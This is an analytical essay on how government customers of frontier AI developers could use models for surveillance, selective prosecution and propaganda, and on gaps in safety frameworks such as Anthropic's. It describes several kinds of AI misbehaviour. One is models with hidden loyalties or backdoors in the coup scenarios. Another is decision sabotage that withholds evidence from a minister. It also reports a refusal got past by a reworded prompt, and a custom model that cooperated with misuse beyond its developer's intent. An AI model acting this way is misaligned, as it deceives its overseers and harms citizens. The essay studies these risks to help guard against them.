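# Government and National-Security Customers as a Power-Concentration Risk in AI Developers' Safety Frameworks

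## Government customers, safety frameworks and usage policies

Frontier AI developers, such as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They sell to the public and to businesses, and now also supply armies, intelligence agencies and other state bodies. A government customer is a state body that uses a developer's models, or a contractor acting for such a body.

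These customers mostly use the models for office work. But some of them also command police, soldiers and secret services, which raises the risk of power concentration, where a small group gains control over a state or society that other institutions can no longer limit or reverse. Domestic checks, the institutions and people able to stop a government's abuses, normally prevent this. They include courts, legislatures, elections, the press, and officials or soldiers who refuse orders.

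Suppose a president loses an election, decides to stay in office and wants to arrest the opposition's organisers. Finding them takes hundreds of analysts to read messages, bank records and travel data. Some of the analysts will refuse, and one or two may tell a journalist, whose story may lead a judge to block the arrests. Now suppose the president has an AI model that can read the same records in an afternoon, run by five loyal officials. The law is the same and the courts are still open, but none of the officials will refuse, and the judge may learn of the plan only after the arrests.

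Public argument often confuses misuse by a government customer with two other dangers, which are a government stealing a model from its developer and a company using its own models to seize power without any government's help. Misuse by a customer needs its own remedies. Guarding a model against thieves does not stop a customer with a valid contract. The obvious remedy for a company seizing power is a stronger state, with regulators who can inspect the company or take control of its compute (the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models), but this would make an abusive government more dangerous. People who mainly fear companies therefore tend to want officials to be able to overrule a developer's limits, while people who mainly fear governments want the developer to be able to refuse, though both fears can be reasonable at once.

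### The two documents behind a sale

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits catastrophic risks from its models. The first appeared in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the nonprofit METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counts twelve developers that have published a framework.

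Most frameworks work in roughly the same way. The developer starts with a threat model, a specific account of who could use a model to cause harm, and how. A common example is a person with basic technical training who uses a chatbot to make a known pathogen. The developer then derives a capability threshold from the threat model, a level of ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives such a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Staff test new models against the threshold. If a model crosses it, OpenAI commits to hold back release until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

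The safeguards fall into two broad groups. Some protect the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Others limit what users can get out of the model, for instance by training it to refuse certain requests or by restricting who has access. Some developers also publish risk reports, which are periodic assessments of the catastrophic risks from their models.

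The most common threat models in METR's survey concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. States appear in them as adversaries. For example, the version of Anthropic's policy in the survey, which the company has since replaced, had a threshold for models that substantially help "moderately resourced state programs" to develop weapons of mass destruction. Google DeepMind and NVIDIA also list large-scale manipulation, which could include election interference. None of the twelve companies lists the threat of a government buying a model and using it against its own country's institutions.

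A usage policy is the set of contract terms that prohibit customers from using a model in certain ways. Customers promise the developer that they will follow these terms, unlike a safety framework, which contains the developer's promises about its own conduct.

Safety frameworks and usage policies also differ in legal force. Safety frameworks began as voluntary commitments that developers could rewrite at will. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" one, though the developer still chooses the thresholds. A usage policy has the force of a contract. The developer can warn a customer that breaches it, cut off the customer's access or go to court, but only if it learns of the breach and is willing to lose the business.

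Large customers can also negotiate carve-outs, which are clauses that exempt a named kind of customer from part of the usage policy. An "all lawful uses" clause goes further and lets a government customer use a model for anything the law permits, with no additional limits set by the developer. But the government's own lawyers usually decide first what the law permits, and in the worst case the government can change the law.

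A developer can tie its usage policy to its safety framework. When Anthropic first wrote exceptions for government agencies, it limited them to models at AI Safety Level 2, a low level on its framework's scale of safeguards. Without such a link, a model can pass every test in the framework and still go to a ministry that wants lists of dissidents, because no threshold covers that use. Only the contract could then prohibit it, and an exception for government customers may already have removed the relevant prohibition.

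### How a government gets a model

The simplest route is a direct contract. In July 2025 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on more than 400 pages of the paperwork, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to military intelligence and "warfighting", and those prototypes became the basis of tools now on the Pentagon's classified networks. Such a contract involves collaboration as well as access to software. Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at Cambridge, told Biddle that the companies' engineers were working "in lockstep" with the department.

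AI developers also reach government customers through cloud providers, which rent out computing power and run some of their data centres to government security standards. In 2024 Anthropic offered two of its Claude models through AWS GovCloud, Amazon's service for government work, and through Amazon's marketplace for US intelligence agencies. Google, which owns both the model and the cloud, supplies the Pentagon with Gemini for Government, a package that combines its models with its own authorised data centres (Google Cloud, 2025).

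A contractor can also build the model into a larger product. Palantir, a data-analysis company, makes the Maven Smart System, military software that combines intelligence and helps officers choose targets. Claude entered the Pentagon's classified work through a partnership with Palantir, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). In such arrangements, the agency deals mainly with the contractor, and the developer is further removed from how the agency uses the model.

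Finally, a government can download a model whose developer has published the weights. It then needs no account or continuing service, so the developer cannot cut off its access. The usage terms still apply as a licence, but the developer can do little to enforce them except sue.

Where a model runs affects what its developer can see and which government rules apply. The Pentagon sorts its cloud systems by "Impact Level". Level 5 covers sensitive but unclassified data, and Level 6 covers secret data. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes Level 7 as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. A classified deployment is a model running on a classified network, which is a government network for secret information, separate from the public internet. The developer usually cannot see how the model is used there, because employees without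 a security clearance may not read what users type or what the model answers. Classified networks are one kind of "national security system", the legal term for a US government computer system used for intelligence, military or classified work. Many rules that bind civilian agencies do not apply to these systems.

Some agencies also get a custom government model, a version that the developer adapts for state customers by changing its training, its filters or both. Anthropic calls its line Claude Gov. Developers have a sensible reason to make these versions, since intelligence analysts have to read about bombs and coups, and a model that refuses to discuss them is useless for that work. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported from the same lawsuit that the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI.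 But refusal is also a safeguard. Once a developer has trained it away for one customer, it has to rely on the contract and the customer's good faith to prevent misuse, and safety tests on the public version may reveal little about the version that customer uses.

### How developers entered defence work

An early dispute over military AI arose at Google, which worked on Project Maven, a Pentagon program started in April 2017 to apply AI to drone footage. Employees protested and some resigned. In June 2018, Google said it would not renew the contract, and it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. By contrast, Microsoft said that October that it would sell the Pentagon its AI.

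The newer language-model companies at first restricted military use. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until 10 January 2024, when the company deleted the phrase but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons. In June 2024 Anthropic announced the first exception to its usage policy, which let selected agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis. Meta had barred military use in the licence for Llama, its family of downloadable models, but on 4 November 2024 it opened Llama to US defence and national-security agencies and their contractors. Three days later Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon announced the partnership that brought Claude to classified systems. On 4 February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 pledge on weapons and surveillance.

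Within thirteen months, four developers had loosened their own limits. Google's stated reason was that democracies should lead in AI development and that companies and governments sharing democratic values should work together. Critics attributed the changes to competition for contracts. The dates alone don't establish which motive mattered more, but they show how easily a developer can withdraw a limit that rests only on its own policy.

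On 14 July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract with Pentagon* (2025). Anthropic described its own award as a two-year prototype agreement.

On 9 December 2025 the War Department (2025) launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial models to some three million soldiers, civilian staff and contractors, starting with Google's Gemini. By May 2026 more than 1.3 million of them had used it. Much of that use is probably routine. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Pentagon adviser, described the department to DefenseScoop as "a world of paper" in which models could help fill out rigid forms and format talking points.

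### Who supplies the US military now

Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and xAI's Grok for Government are available on GenAI.mil (Lopez, *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*). xAI is now part of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. ChatGPT and Grok joined the platform on 31 August 2026. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that both had cleared Impact Level 5, so their work on the platform is unclassified.

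The list for classified networks is longer and harder to interpret. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle, all for what the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* calls "lawful operational use". These agreements don't establish that each company's models are running on the networks. A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that day that some of the eight were still finalising their contracts, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described Microsoft and Amazon Web Services as infrastructure companies. The evidence of use is firmer for two of the developers. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that Michael said in September that personnel using Maven now had ChatGPT and Grok.

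Anthropic, whose Claude models were on classified networks before its rivals' models, is missing from both lists. After it refused an "all lawful uses" clause, the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk. This designation is a US government finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it bars the supplier's products from certain government work. An appeals court upheld the exclusion on 25 September 2026, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), although Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to rehear the case. Michael told Vincent and other reporters on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The break may not have been total, since the National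 Security Agency was reportedly using Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, in May despite the ban.

The terms on which the eight companies supply classified networks are mostly secret. In July, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained to the defense secretary that the Pentagon had told Congress nothing about the contracts beyond the "lawful operational use" standard, and she asked for their full text.

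## How a government could use AI against the checks on its power

Whether "lawful operational use" is a strong enough limit depends on what it would have to prevent. No framework in METR's survey has a threat model for misuse by a government customer, so anyone judging a sale to a government has to write one. It should name the customer, how it would get access to the model, the work the model would do, the people who do that work now, and the domestic check that would weaken if the model replaced them. It should also list warning signs that an auditor or an outsider could observe.

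### The need for cooperation

Rulers depend on other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. The commander of the special forces later said the defence minister had ordered him to drag lawmakers out of the building, and that he had not done so. Enough lawmakers got inside to vote against martial law, and it ended within hours.

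Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argued that AI could remove this obstacle. When Filan (2025), in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, interviewed the first of them, a researcher at the Forethought institute, the two began with how people stage coups without AI. Usually part of the army has to join in and most of the rest has to stand aside. If AI systems could do the work of soldiers and officials, a handful of people might need nobody's agreement. The paper is mainly about systems more capable than today's, and it describes three ways this could happen:

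- **Loyalty to one leader.** A head of state or a general replaces staff with AI systems that obey that person, whatever the law says.
- **Hidden loyalties.** Someone with control over training builds a system that passes its safety tests but secretly serves them, and the army or the government then installs it widely.
- **Exclusive access.** A small group has much better AI than anyone else for hacking, planning, weapons design or persuasion, and uses the lead to gain power before others can respond.

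A government customer with a valid contract could pursue the first and last of these without stealing anything. A ministry can order a custom model, write its instructions and decide which officials may use it. A spy agency that gets a model with strong hacking abilities months before the legislature's experts can examine it already has a mild form of exclusive access. Hidden loyalties are more likely to come from inside the developer or a contractor, though an official who supervises the custom training might try to plant one.

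A government could use AI against the checks on its power without staging a coup. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has made a similar point about autocracies in his essays. Today's models can already do some of the work of an elected government's officials, so four narrower mechanisms deserve attention now.

### Surveillance that joins up data

An interior ministry already holds tax, vehicle, border and phone records. Where the law allows, it can also buy data such as the location histories that data brokers collect from phone apps. Most of these records reveal little on their own, but together they may identify a journalist's source. For example, location data might place a phone near a government office on Tuesday evening, a vehicle record might show whose car was outside, and a phone record might show that the car's owner called a newspaper the next morning.

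Investigators could always piece together records on one suspect, and ordinary software can match records in tidy tables. Language models can also read messy text in many languages, guess that two differently spelled names belong to one person, and write up the result for a superior. A ministry can therefore search the whole population for suspects. This mainly weakens the press and the courts. Sources stop talking to journalists, and judges who approve surveillance one person at a time never receive a request they could reject.

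Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on abuses the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes such a system in Mali. One subscriber, probably an independent consultant working with the state intelligence service, used Claude to design and write Lakana 360, a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It collects call records, texts and voice traffic, recognises people by voice when they change SIM cards, flags those who use encryption, and infers secret meetings.

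Malian law requires a court order for the disclosure of certain records. The consultant had the warrant requirement removed from the component that writes a dossier on any phone number, and that component keeps its data indefinitely. Claude built the software, while a different model running on local machines writes the dossiers. Anthropic does not link the platform to any particular arrest, but it notes that Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting opposition figures and journalists.

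The removal of a warrant check is one of the clearest warning signs an auditor could find. Other signs include bulk data purchases by an agency with no investigation that would explain them, and searches to identify who was at a particular place or meeting.

### What it costs to read everyone's letters

Surveillance on this scale used to take an enormous staff. Hoyer's *The politics of Germany's Stasi archives* reports that the Stasi, communist East Germany's secret police, had one officer for every 180 people at its peak, compared with about one for every 10,000 in the Nazi Gestapo. The Stasi also had some 189,000 informants in 1989, in a country of about 16.4 million, and officers and informants together made up roughly one person in sixty.

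In October 1989 the Stasi's postal department had 2,192 officers, according to the online archive Stasi-Mediathek. Some of them wore postal uniforms and picked out letters in fifteen sorting offices. Couriers took the letters to Stasi buildings, where colleagues steamed them open, copied them and resealed them, usually within twelve hours.

According to a thesis written inside the Stasi, an evaluator could get through about 800 letters a day. Arno Polzin, in *Staatssicherheit. Ein Lesebuch zur DDR-Geheimpolizei*, an essay collection from Germany's federal archives, finds it hard to believe that anyone could keep this up, given the variety of handwriting and an ever longer list of criteria. He adds that the Stasi never had enough people to analyse everything it could intercept. The calculation below still uses the figure and assumes that all 2,192 officers spent the day reading. Both choices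 overstate the volume of mail and therefore the cost of using a model to read it.

The prices come from Anthropic's *Pricing* as of October 2026. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model, costs $0.50 per million tokens read and $2.50 per million tokens written if the customer can wait for the results. A token is a piece of text, about three quarters of an English word. The lengths of the letters and the model's notes are assumptions.

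| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Letters a day (2,192 officers × 800) | 1.75 million |
| Model reads a 300-word letter and brief instructions (500 tokens) | $0.00025 |
| Model writes a 75-word note on it (100 tokens) | $0.00025 |
| Cost of one officer's supposed daily reading | $0.40 |
| Cost of the whole department's supposed daily reading | about $880 |

That comes to about $320,000 a year, or the pay of five officials at $64,000 each. Reading everything a population writes would cost more, but still very little for a state. If each of 16.4 million people wrote 1,000 words a day and the model wrote one note on each person, the bill would be about $16,000 a day, or $5.8 million a year.

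This calculation is an illustration, not an estimate of any agency's budget. It leaves out the cost of storing the messages and of obtaining them, which encryption can make much more expensive. It also doesn't account for the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly flagged one letter in a hundred, officers would receive about 17,500 innocent letters a day, and checking them at the Stasi's supposed pace would take 22 people. An agency willing to harass innocent people could skip the check. Any agency would still need people to make arrests, conduct interrogations and run informants.

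The Stasi's postal work also suggests a weakness in contract terms that defer to the law. Opening letters on this scale was generally illegal in East Germany, Polzin writes, but the officers were following ministerial orders and believed they were in the right. The criminal code punished violations of postal secrecy, but the clause covered only people working for the post office, so it did not apply to Stasi officers.

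A developer could write the missing threat model in a few lines. For example, an interior ministry with a lawful contract could give the model phone, travel and purchased location data and ask it to find three journalists' sources. A small office could then do in a week what once took a hundred analysts. To test for this, the developer's staff could hide fifty fictional sources in invented records of 100,000 people, then measure how many hours of work it takes to find them with and without the model. The developer could base a capability threshold on the labour saved.

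### Selective investigation of opponents

Laws on tax, campaign money and expenses are so detailed that checking many politicians closely will turn up something. Normally nobody has time to check that many, which protects them. A model that reads tax returns, expense claims and old social media posts makes these checks easy. Suppose one politician in twenty has a real error in their tax returns. A ministry that checks 400 opposition politicians and 20 from the governing party will find about twenty cases in the first group and one in the second. All of these cases may hold up in court, because a judge examines the evidence in each one and rarely asks how the government chose whom to examine.

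The damage is mainly to elections, because candidates under investigation lose time, money and perhaps the right to stand. The courts may handle each case properly and still serve the government's purpose overall.

Anthropic found state-linked users who picked a person and then looked for something to use against them. In China, an operator had Claude fill in dossier templates on Catholic cardinals, Taiwanese Presbyterian leaders, Tibetan Buddhists and members of the Falun Gong movement. Each template had a place for scandals and for the target's *zhuashou*, or "grab handle", an official term for leverage. In Iran, two units linked to paramilitary and domestic security agencies used 16 accounts for work connected to a case-management system called Arman. A file in Arman held a person's national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and had a tab marked "action". One unit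 used an analysis of 155,216 tweets to name 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. There is also evidence that the units vetted candidates for official positions.

Compiling dossiers on foreign clergy is very different from rigging a prosecution, and Anthropic doesn't show that any of these files led to a trial. But both start by picking a target, and that leaves evidence. An auditor could look for searches that name a person but no suspected offence, or compare the opposition's share of investigations with its share of politicians.

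Another sign is a case file that doesn't show where a lead came from. Stasi investigators kept two files on each case, as Roger Engelmann describes in the Bundesarchiv collection. The official file went to the prosecutor. The other held internal correspondence and reports from informers in the cells, and the Stasi's rules forbade showing it to the prosecutor. Today, a log of an agency's questions to a model would hide the source of a lead in the same way if prosecutors and defence lawyers could not obtain it.

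### Replacing people who might refuse

A leader can use AI to bypass reluctant officials gradually. At first a model drafts lists and summaries, and officials approve each one. They find few errors, so their managers ask them to check only a sample. Later a small office runs the whole process, and nobody outside it sees enough to object or leak. This also weakens courts and newspapers, which often learn of abuses from officials.

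According to Anthropic, a Chinese intelligence unit for religious affairs once comprised many teams of analysts and has shrunk to a single office that produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. This is good evidence that models can replace this kind of labour. But nothing suggests that the analysts would have refused the work, so the case doesn't show what happens when staff object.

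Replacing soldiers is much further off. Anthropic found people in Russia, probably freelancers, using Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones that would choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. They had got as far as running simulations and loading code onto circuit boards. Even a working swarm could not replace the soldiers who guard a ministry or hold prisoners.

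A model's refusals could in principle make up for some of the human refusals that are lost, but so far they are easier to overcome. In a Chinese case, Claude refused to process and write a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest. The user tried a different prompt and got guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which could mean coercive questioning, close monitoring or stopping them from filing petitions. A human official who refused could also have warned the ten people. With a custom model trained not to refuse such requests, the user would not even have needed a second prompt.

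The warning signs are mostly administrative. A ministry might stop requiring a second signature, move a task from the career civil service into the leader's own office, or ask for a model that rarely refuses requests for domestic police work. Another sign is an office that can rewrite the model's instructions without leaving a record. Any of these can have an innocent explanation, such as saving money, but that explanation is less plausible when the lawyers and inspectors who objected have just lost their jobs.

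### Covert persuasion

Governments can also secretly try to change voters' beliefs or mislead legislators about what the public believes and wants. An official chooses the message, a model rewrites it in the voices of hundreds of invented citizens, and software posts the results. This weakens elections and the press.

Anthropic linked one such operation with high confidence to officials of the United Arab Emirates. Its operator ran about 300 fake influencer accounts, copied the identity of a Swiss organisation to publish human-rights reports, and wrote testimony for two people to deliver to the UN Human Rights Council as their own. The operator also compiled profiles of journalists and 18 members of the European Parliament. The targets were foreign institutions, but a government could use the same method at home.

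The domestic examples are smaller. In Iran, a user working alongside one of the surveillance units cloned the voices of three Iranian writers and prepared stories for the Supreme Leader's succession. In Kenya, one user produced batches of fifty posts that praised the energy minister and claimed the opposition coalition was falling apart before the 2027 election. Anthropic found no evidence that the Kenyan government was involved, and the user also promoted retail brands with the same method.

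There is little sign that any of this worked. Most of the influence operations drew little or no real engagement before Anthropic stopped them, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). The Kenyan posts did not spread beyond the user's own network of accounts, and Anthropic could not confirm that the ghost-written testimony or the profiles reached their intended audiences. Early detection may explain some of these failures. For now, though, the evidence for covert persuasion is much weaker than the evidence for surveillance.

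Outsiders also have a better chance of spotting propaganda, because it has to be public to have an effect. They can look for near-identical posts on the same day, public money going to marketing firms with no published campaign, and witnesses who can't say who wrote their statements.

### What detected cases leave out

Anthropic's investigators found these cases by examining accounts on the company's own service, in the Kenyan case after a tip from OpenAI. They could study the users' requests and Claude's replies and ban the accounts. But a ban doesn't undo finished work, and the Malian platform kept running because it no longer needed Claude. Jacob Klein, who leads the team, also said in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* that some users move to open-source models when Anthropic's safeguards get in their way.

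None of this is evidence of how agencies behave on classified networks, where a developer's investigators usually can't run the same searches. An agency with a carve-out from Anthropic's usage policy might also have permission to do some of the analysis that broke the policy in the company's surveillance cases. A lack of reported abuse by such customers is therefore weak evidence that they behave well, and no evidence that they behave badly.

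Anthropic also chose its most notable and novel cases, so nobody can calculate from them how common state misuse is. The cases do show that repression doesn't require the best models. All the surveillance cases involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more powerful Fable or Mythos models, so a developer that looked for this threat only in its most capable systems would have missed them all.

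### Objections to the argument

Some people doubt that AI adds much to the power states already have. Klein told Axios that AI makes surveillance cheaper and more efficient but has not fundamentally changed whom governments target. East Germany controlled its courts without AI, since the Stasi could effectively veto the appointment of prosecutors and judges who handled its cases. The information the Stasi collected also did not save the state. On 13 November 1989, four days after the Berlin Wall opened, the Stasi's chief, Erich Mielke, complained to parliament that the leadership had not always taken account of his ministry's reports.

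This is a good objection where a dictatorship has already disposed of the courts and the opposition. It is weaker in a democracy, where the cost of surveillance and the difficulty of finding willing staff help restrain the government. But the historian Philipp Springer told the German broadcaster DW that people joined the Stasi for the feeling of power over their fellow citizens, the promise of interesting work and a very secure job, so refusal appears to be a less dependable check than the South Korean case suggests. Still, the Stasi had forty years to recruit such people, whereas an elected leader who turns against the constitution inherits officials whom earlier governments hired. AI would help such a leader most before loyalists could replace those officials.

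Another reply is that institutions adapt. Reporters can use the same models to search leaked archives, opposition parties can check the government's accounts, and courts can demand records of how an agency used AI. This seems plausible for influence campaigns, which happen in public, but it is less reassuring for secret surveillance, because a court can't demand records of a system it doesn't know about. Slow adaptation is also a problem, since an agency can change a model's instructions in an afternoon, while a legislature may need a year to pass a law.

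Coups also fail for reasons that have little to do with staffing. Officers tend to back the side they expect to win, crowds fill the streets, or the plotters plan badly. A model that can read letters also can't physically occupy a television station. These are strong reasons to doubt that a few people could seize a country with today's AI. They matter less for the slower mechanisms, which could help a government win the next election against an opposition it has spied on and prosecuted. Several of the things that defeat coups, such as strikes and wavering officers, are also refusals to cooperate.

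Finally, plotters who replaced people with AI would have to trust the AI. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* on the forum LessWrong argued that they could not easily use people to control it, which would make it very easy for a misaligned system, one with aims of its own, to take power. This might deter a careful leader, but a reckless one would expose everybody to the danger of an AI takeover as well as a coup. The risk arises mainly when AI replaces people wholesale, and is much lower when a ministry uses a model to sort letters.

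## Checking whether a safety framework covers a government deployment

Suppose the interior ministry that wants to find journalists' sources signs a lawful contract for a custom model. The developer has a safety framework, but the framework may not apply to this sale. Six questions, which a reader can mostly answer from the published text, will find the main gaps:

1. Is the model in scope? Some frameworks cover only models that the public can use, or only those the company built itself.
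2. Is the customer among the threat actors? A framework may treat states only as thieves and hackers.
3. Does any capability threshold track the harm? The threshold has to measure the kind of work that the customer wants done.
4. Must the safeguards run on this deployment? Developers sometimes exempt trusted customers from filters or monitoring.
5. Who reviews the contract? The reviewer needs the power to stop the sale and a reason to look for this harm.
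6. What may the developer redact? Outsiders can't check an assessment if the important paragraph is missing.

If the framework does not treat the ministry as a threat actor, or has no threshold covering what the ministry plans to do, the developer can follow the framework and still complete the sale. The answers on safeguards, contracts and redactions then show whether anyone is likely to notice.

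### Anthropic's policy, clause by clause

Anthropic's safety framework is its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it rewrote in full in February 2026 and has revised four times since. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as the current version on 2 December. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), from April, is a useful comparison.

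In both versions, each capability threshold comes with two sets of measures. One is what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do. The other contains some of the policy's strongest sentences, but it consists of recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone.

The April version required risk reports to cover all "publicly deployed" models, plus internal models that posed significant risks beyond those of models already covered. The July version keeps the first requirement but covers internal models only if they pose much greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Neither version defines "publicly deployed". A model that only government customers can use is neither clearly public nor clearly internal, so Anthropic could arguably leave it out of a risk report without breaking the policy. Anthropic may include extra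 models voluntarily, but under the policy this creates no further commitments.

The July version also lets a risk report describe the company as of a date up to 30 days before publication. Reports come every three to six months, so a government deployment that began just after one report's cut-off date could go unreported for about seven months.

The most relevant sentence on threat actors is in the row on automated research, which concerns AI that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress. Once AI can do either, Anthropic recommends that developers make a convincing case that their models would not make any user, even one "backed by top-tier states", much more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Read literally, this covers the ministry's officials, who are users backed by a state.

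The surrounding text makes that reading less convincing. The suggested measures guard against stolen weights and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its limits), but a ministry with a contract and a custom model doesn't need to steal weights or jailbreak anything. The sentence is also one of the industry recommendations. Anthropic reserves "catastrophic" for the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Exposing three journalists' sources would not qualify, and the loss of free elections in one country might not either.

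Elsewhere, states appear as attackers. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a project, completed in October 2026, to find jailbreaks automatically, partly to stay ahead of state-sponsored teams that try to bypass the company's safeguards.

The policy comes closer to addressing power concentration in its table of thresholds. The four rows cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The last row concerns research that could rapidly disrupt "the global balance of power". Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) explains that fast progress could change power structures within nations as well as between them. Its example is an authoritarian regime that takes a lead in AI and gains new powers to wage war and surveil its citizens. Anthropic considers the possible stakes several times larger than those of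 its other threat models.

But the company tests for this danger by checking whether a model can do AI research. For the February report, it surveyed 16 of its technical staff, and none expected Claude Opus 4.6 to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. A model that fails this test can still read a population's letters, and the policy sets no threshold for how much labour that saves.

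The safeguards also allow exceptions. Anthropic promises to maintain its "ASL-3" protections, which include classifiers (separate programs that screen users' inputs and the model's answers). The same list allows trusted users to be exempted from the classifiers, and the policy doesn't specify whether a government agency counts as trusted. Even without an exemption, the classifiers would do little to stop the ministry from unmasking a source, because they mainly look for content about chemical and biological weapons.

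Both versions require a Responsible Scaling Officer to review "major contracts (e.g., deployment partnerships) for consistency with this policy". This clause seems the most promising, and it is a real check inside the company because the officer also approves deployment decisions. But the policy has no rule against a customer like the ministry, so an officer who applied it conscientiously could approve the ministry's contract. Employees can report breaches anonymously, with protection against retaliation, but this doesn't cover a sale that the policy permits.

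### What Anthropic can leave out

Anthropic may redact its risk reports to comply with national-security restrictions or with "contractual obligations with third parties". The second ground is broad because a government customer could put a secrecy clause in its contract, which Anthropic could cite to justify a redaction.

Under the July version, Anthropic must now disclose that each redaction exists and aims to give a brief reason for it. But the full report has to reach only 200 employees, whereas in April it went to all staff with regular clearance.

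Outside reviewers see more than the public does, but they may not publish matters of national security. A full external review is required only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and also omits information that readers would need to judge the risk. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, has also been able to request one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust did not request one for the August 2026 report.

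METR did review the August report's section on misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their work in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions. Reviewers who work from the company's own account can criticise its reasoning, but they can't discover how an agency uses a model if the company doesn't know.

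### The test of Claude Gov

For the February report, Anthropic did assess a government model, the main Claude Gov model of the time. This was a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with light additional training to make it refuse less in classified settings. Another Claude model, acting as an investigator, held simulated conversations with Claude Gov, and a third model scored them. Because of technical limitations, Anthropic used a somewhat simpler set-up than for its newest public models.

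Claude Gov cooperated significantly more often with tasks that would normally count as misuse. In some cases it went beyond the behaviours Anthropic had meant to permit, possibly because training it to refuse less also affected how it handled other kinds of request. Anthropic found little or no change in deception or sabotage.

Anthropic then concluded that it had no specific concern about sabotage from the model. It acknowledged that the extra cooperation might matter for misuse, but did not consider it highly relevant to the threat of a model acting on its own aims, which it was assessing. The only heading on Claude Gov in the report's contents is in the chapter on sabotage. So the company measured something close to the danger of an abusive customer, but its report had no obvious place to assess the result.

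Two footnotes in this passage contain redactions, one after the sentence about unintended cooperation and the other after the conclusion. Anthropic attributes both to protecting intellectual property, not national security, so a developer can withhold as much to protect its commercial interests as to protect its customer's secrets.

This evidence is useful, and Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing it when its policy arguably did not require it to. But it comes from simulated conversations and doesn't show what intelligence analysts asked the model to do.

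### A model that betrays a government and a model that obeys one

The February report also has a section titled "decision sabotage within major governments", which could mislead a reader looking for government misuse.

In decision sabotage, a minister might ask a model for an honest summary of the evidence before a military strike, and the model, pursuing a different goal, leaves out reports that would make the minister hesitate. The minister is a victim in that case. A model can also harm people by doing exactly what a minister asks. If the minister requests the names of every official who has spoken to a newspaper and gets an accurate list, the victims are the officials, the newspaper and eventually the voters.

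A test for sabotage will not detect the second case. Anthropic thinks sabotage is unlikely mainly because it believes Claude Opus 4.6 has no consistent aims that would lead it to deceive the officials it works for. A perfectly obedient model would pass the test and still do what an abusive minister wants. The two dangers overlap if somebody plants a hidden loyalty in the model. Anthropic considers such backdoors unlikely to succeed, but it concedes that its "limited visibility into government use" makes realistic testing harder. Its example involves an adversary planting the backdoor, not an official of the customer.

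Anthropic takes the sabotage risk seriously and believes governments account for a large majority of the risk outside AI developers' own use. It rates the model's lack of bad aims as a strong protection, governments' slow and limited adoption of AI as moderate, and monitoring as weak.

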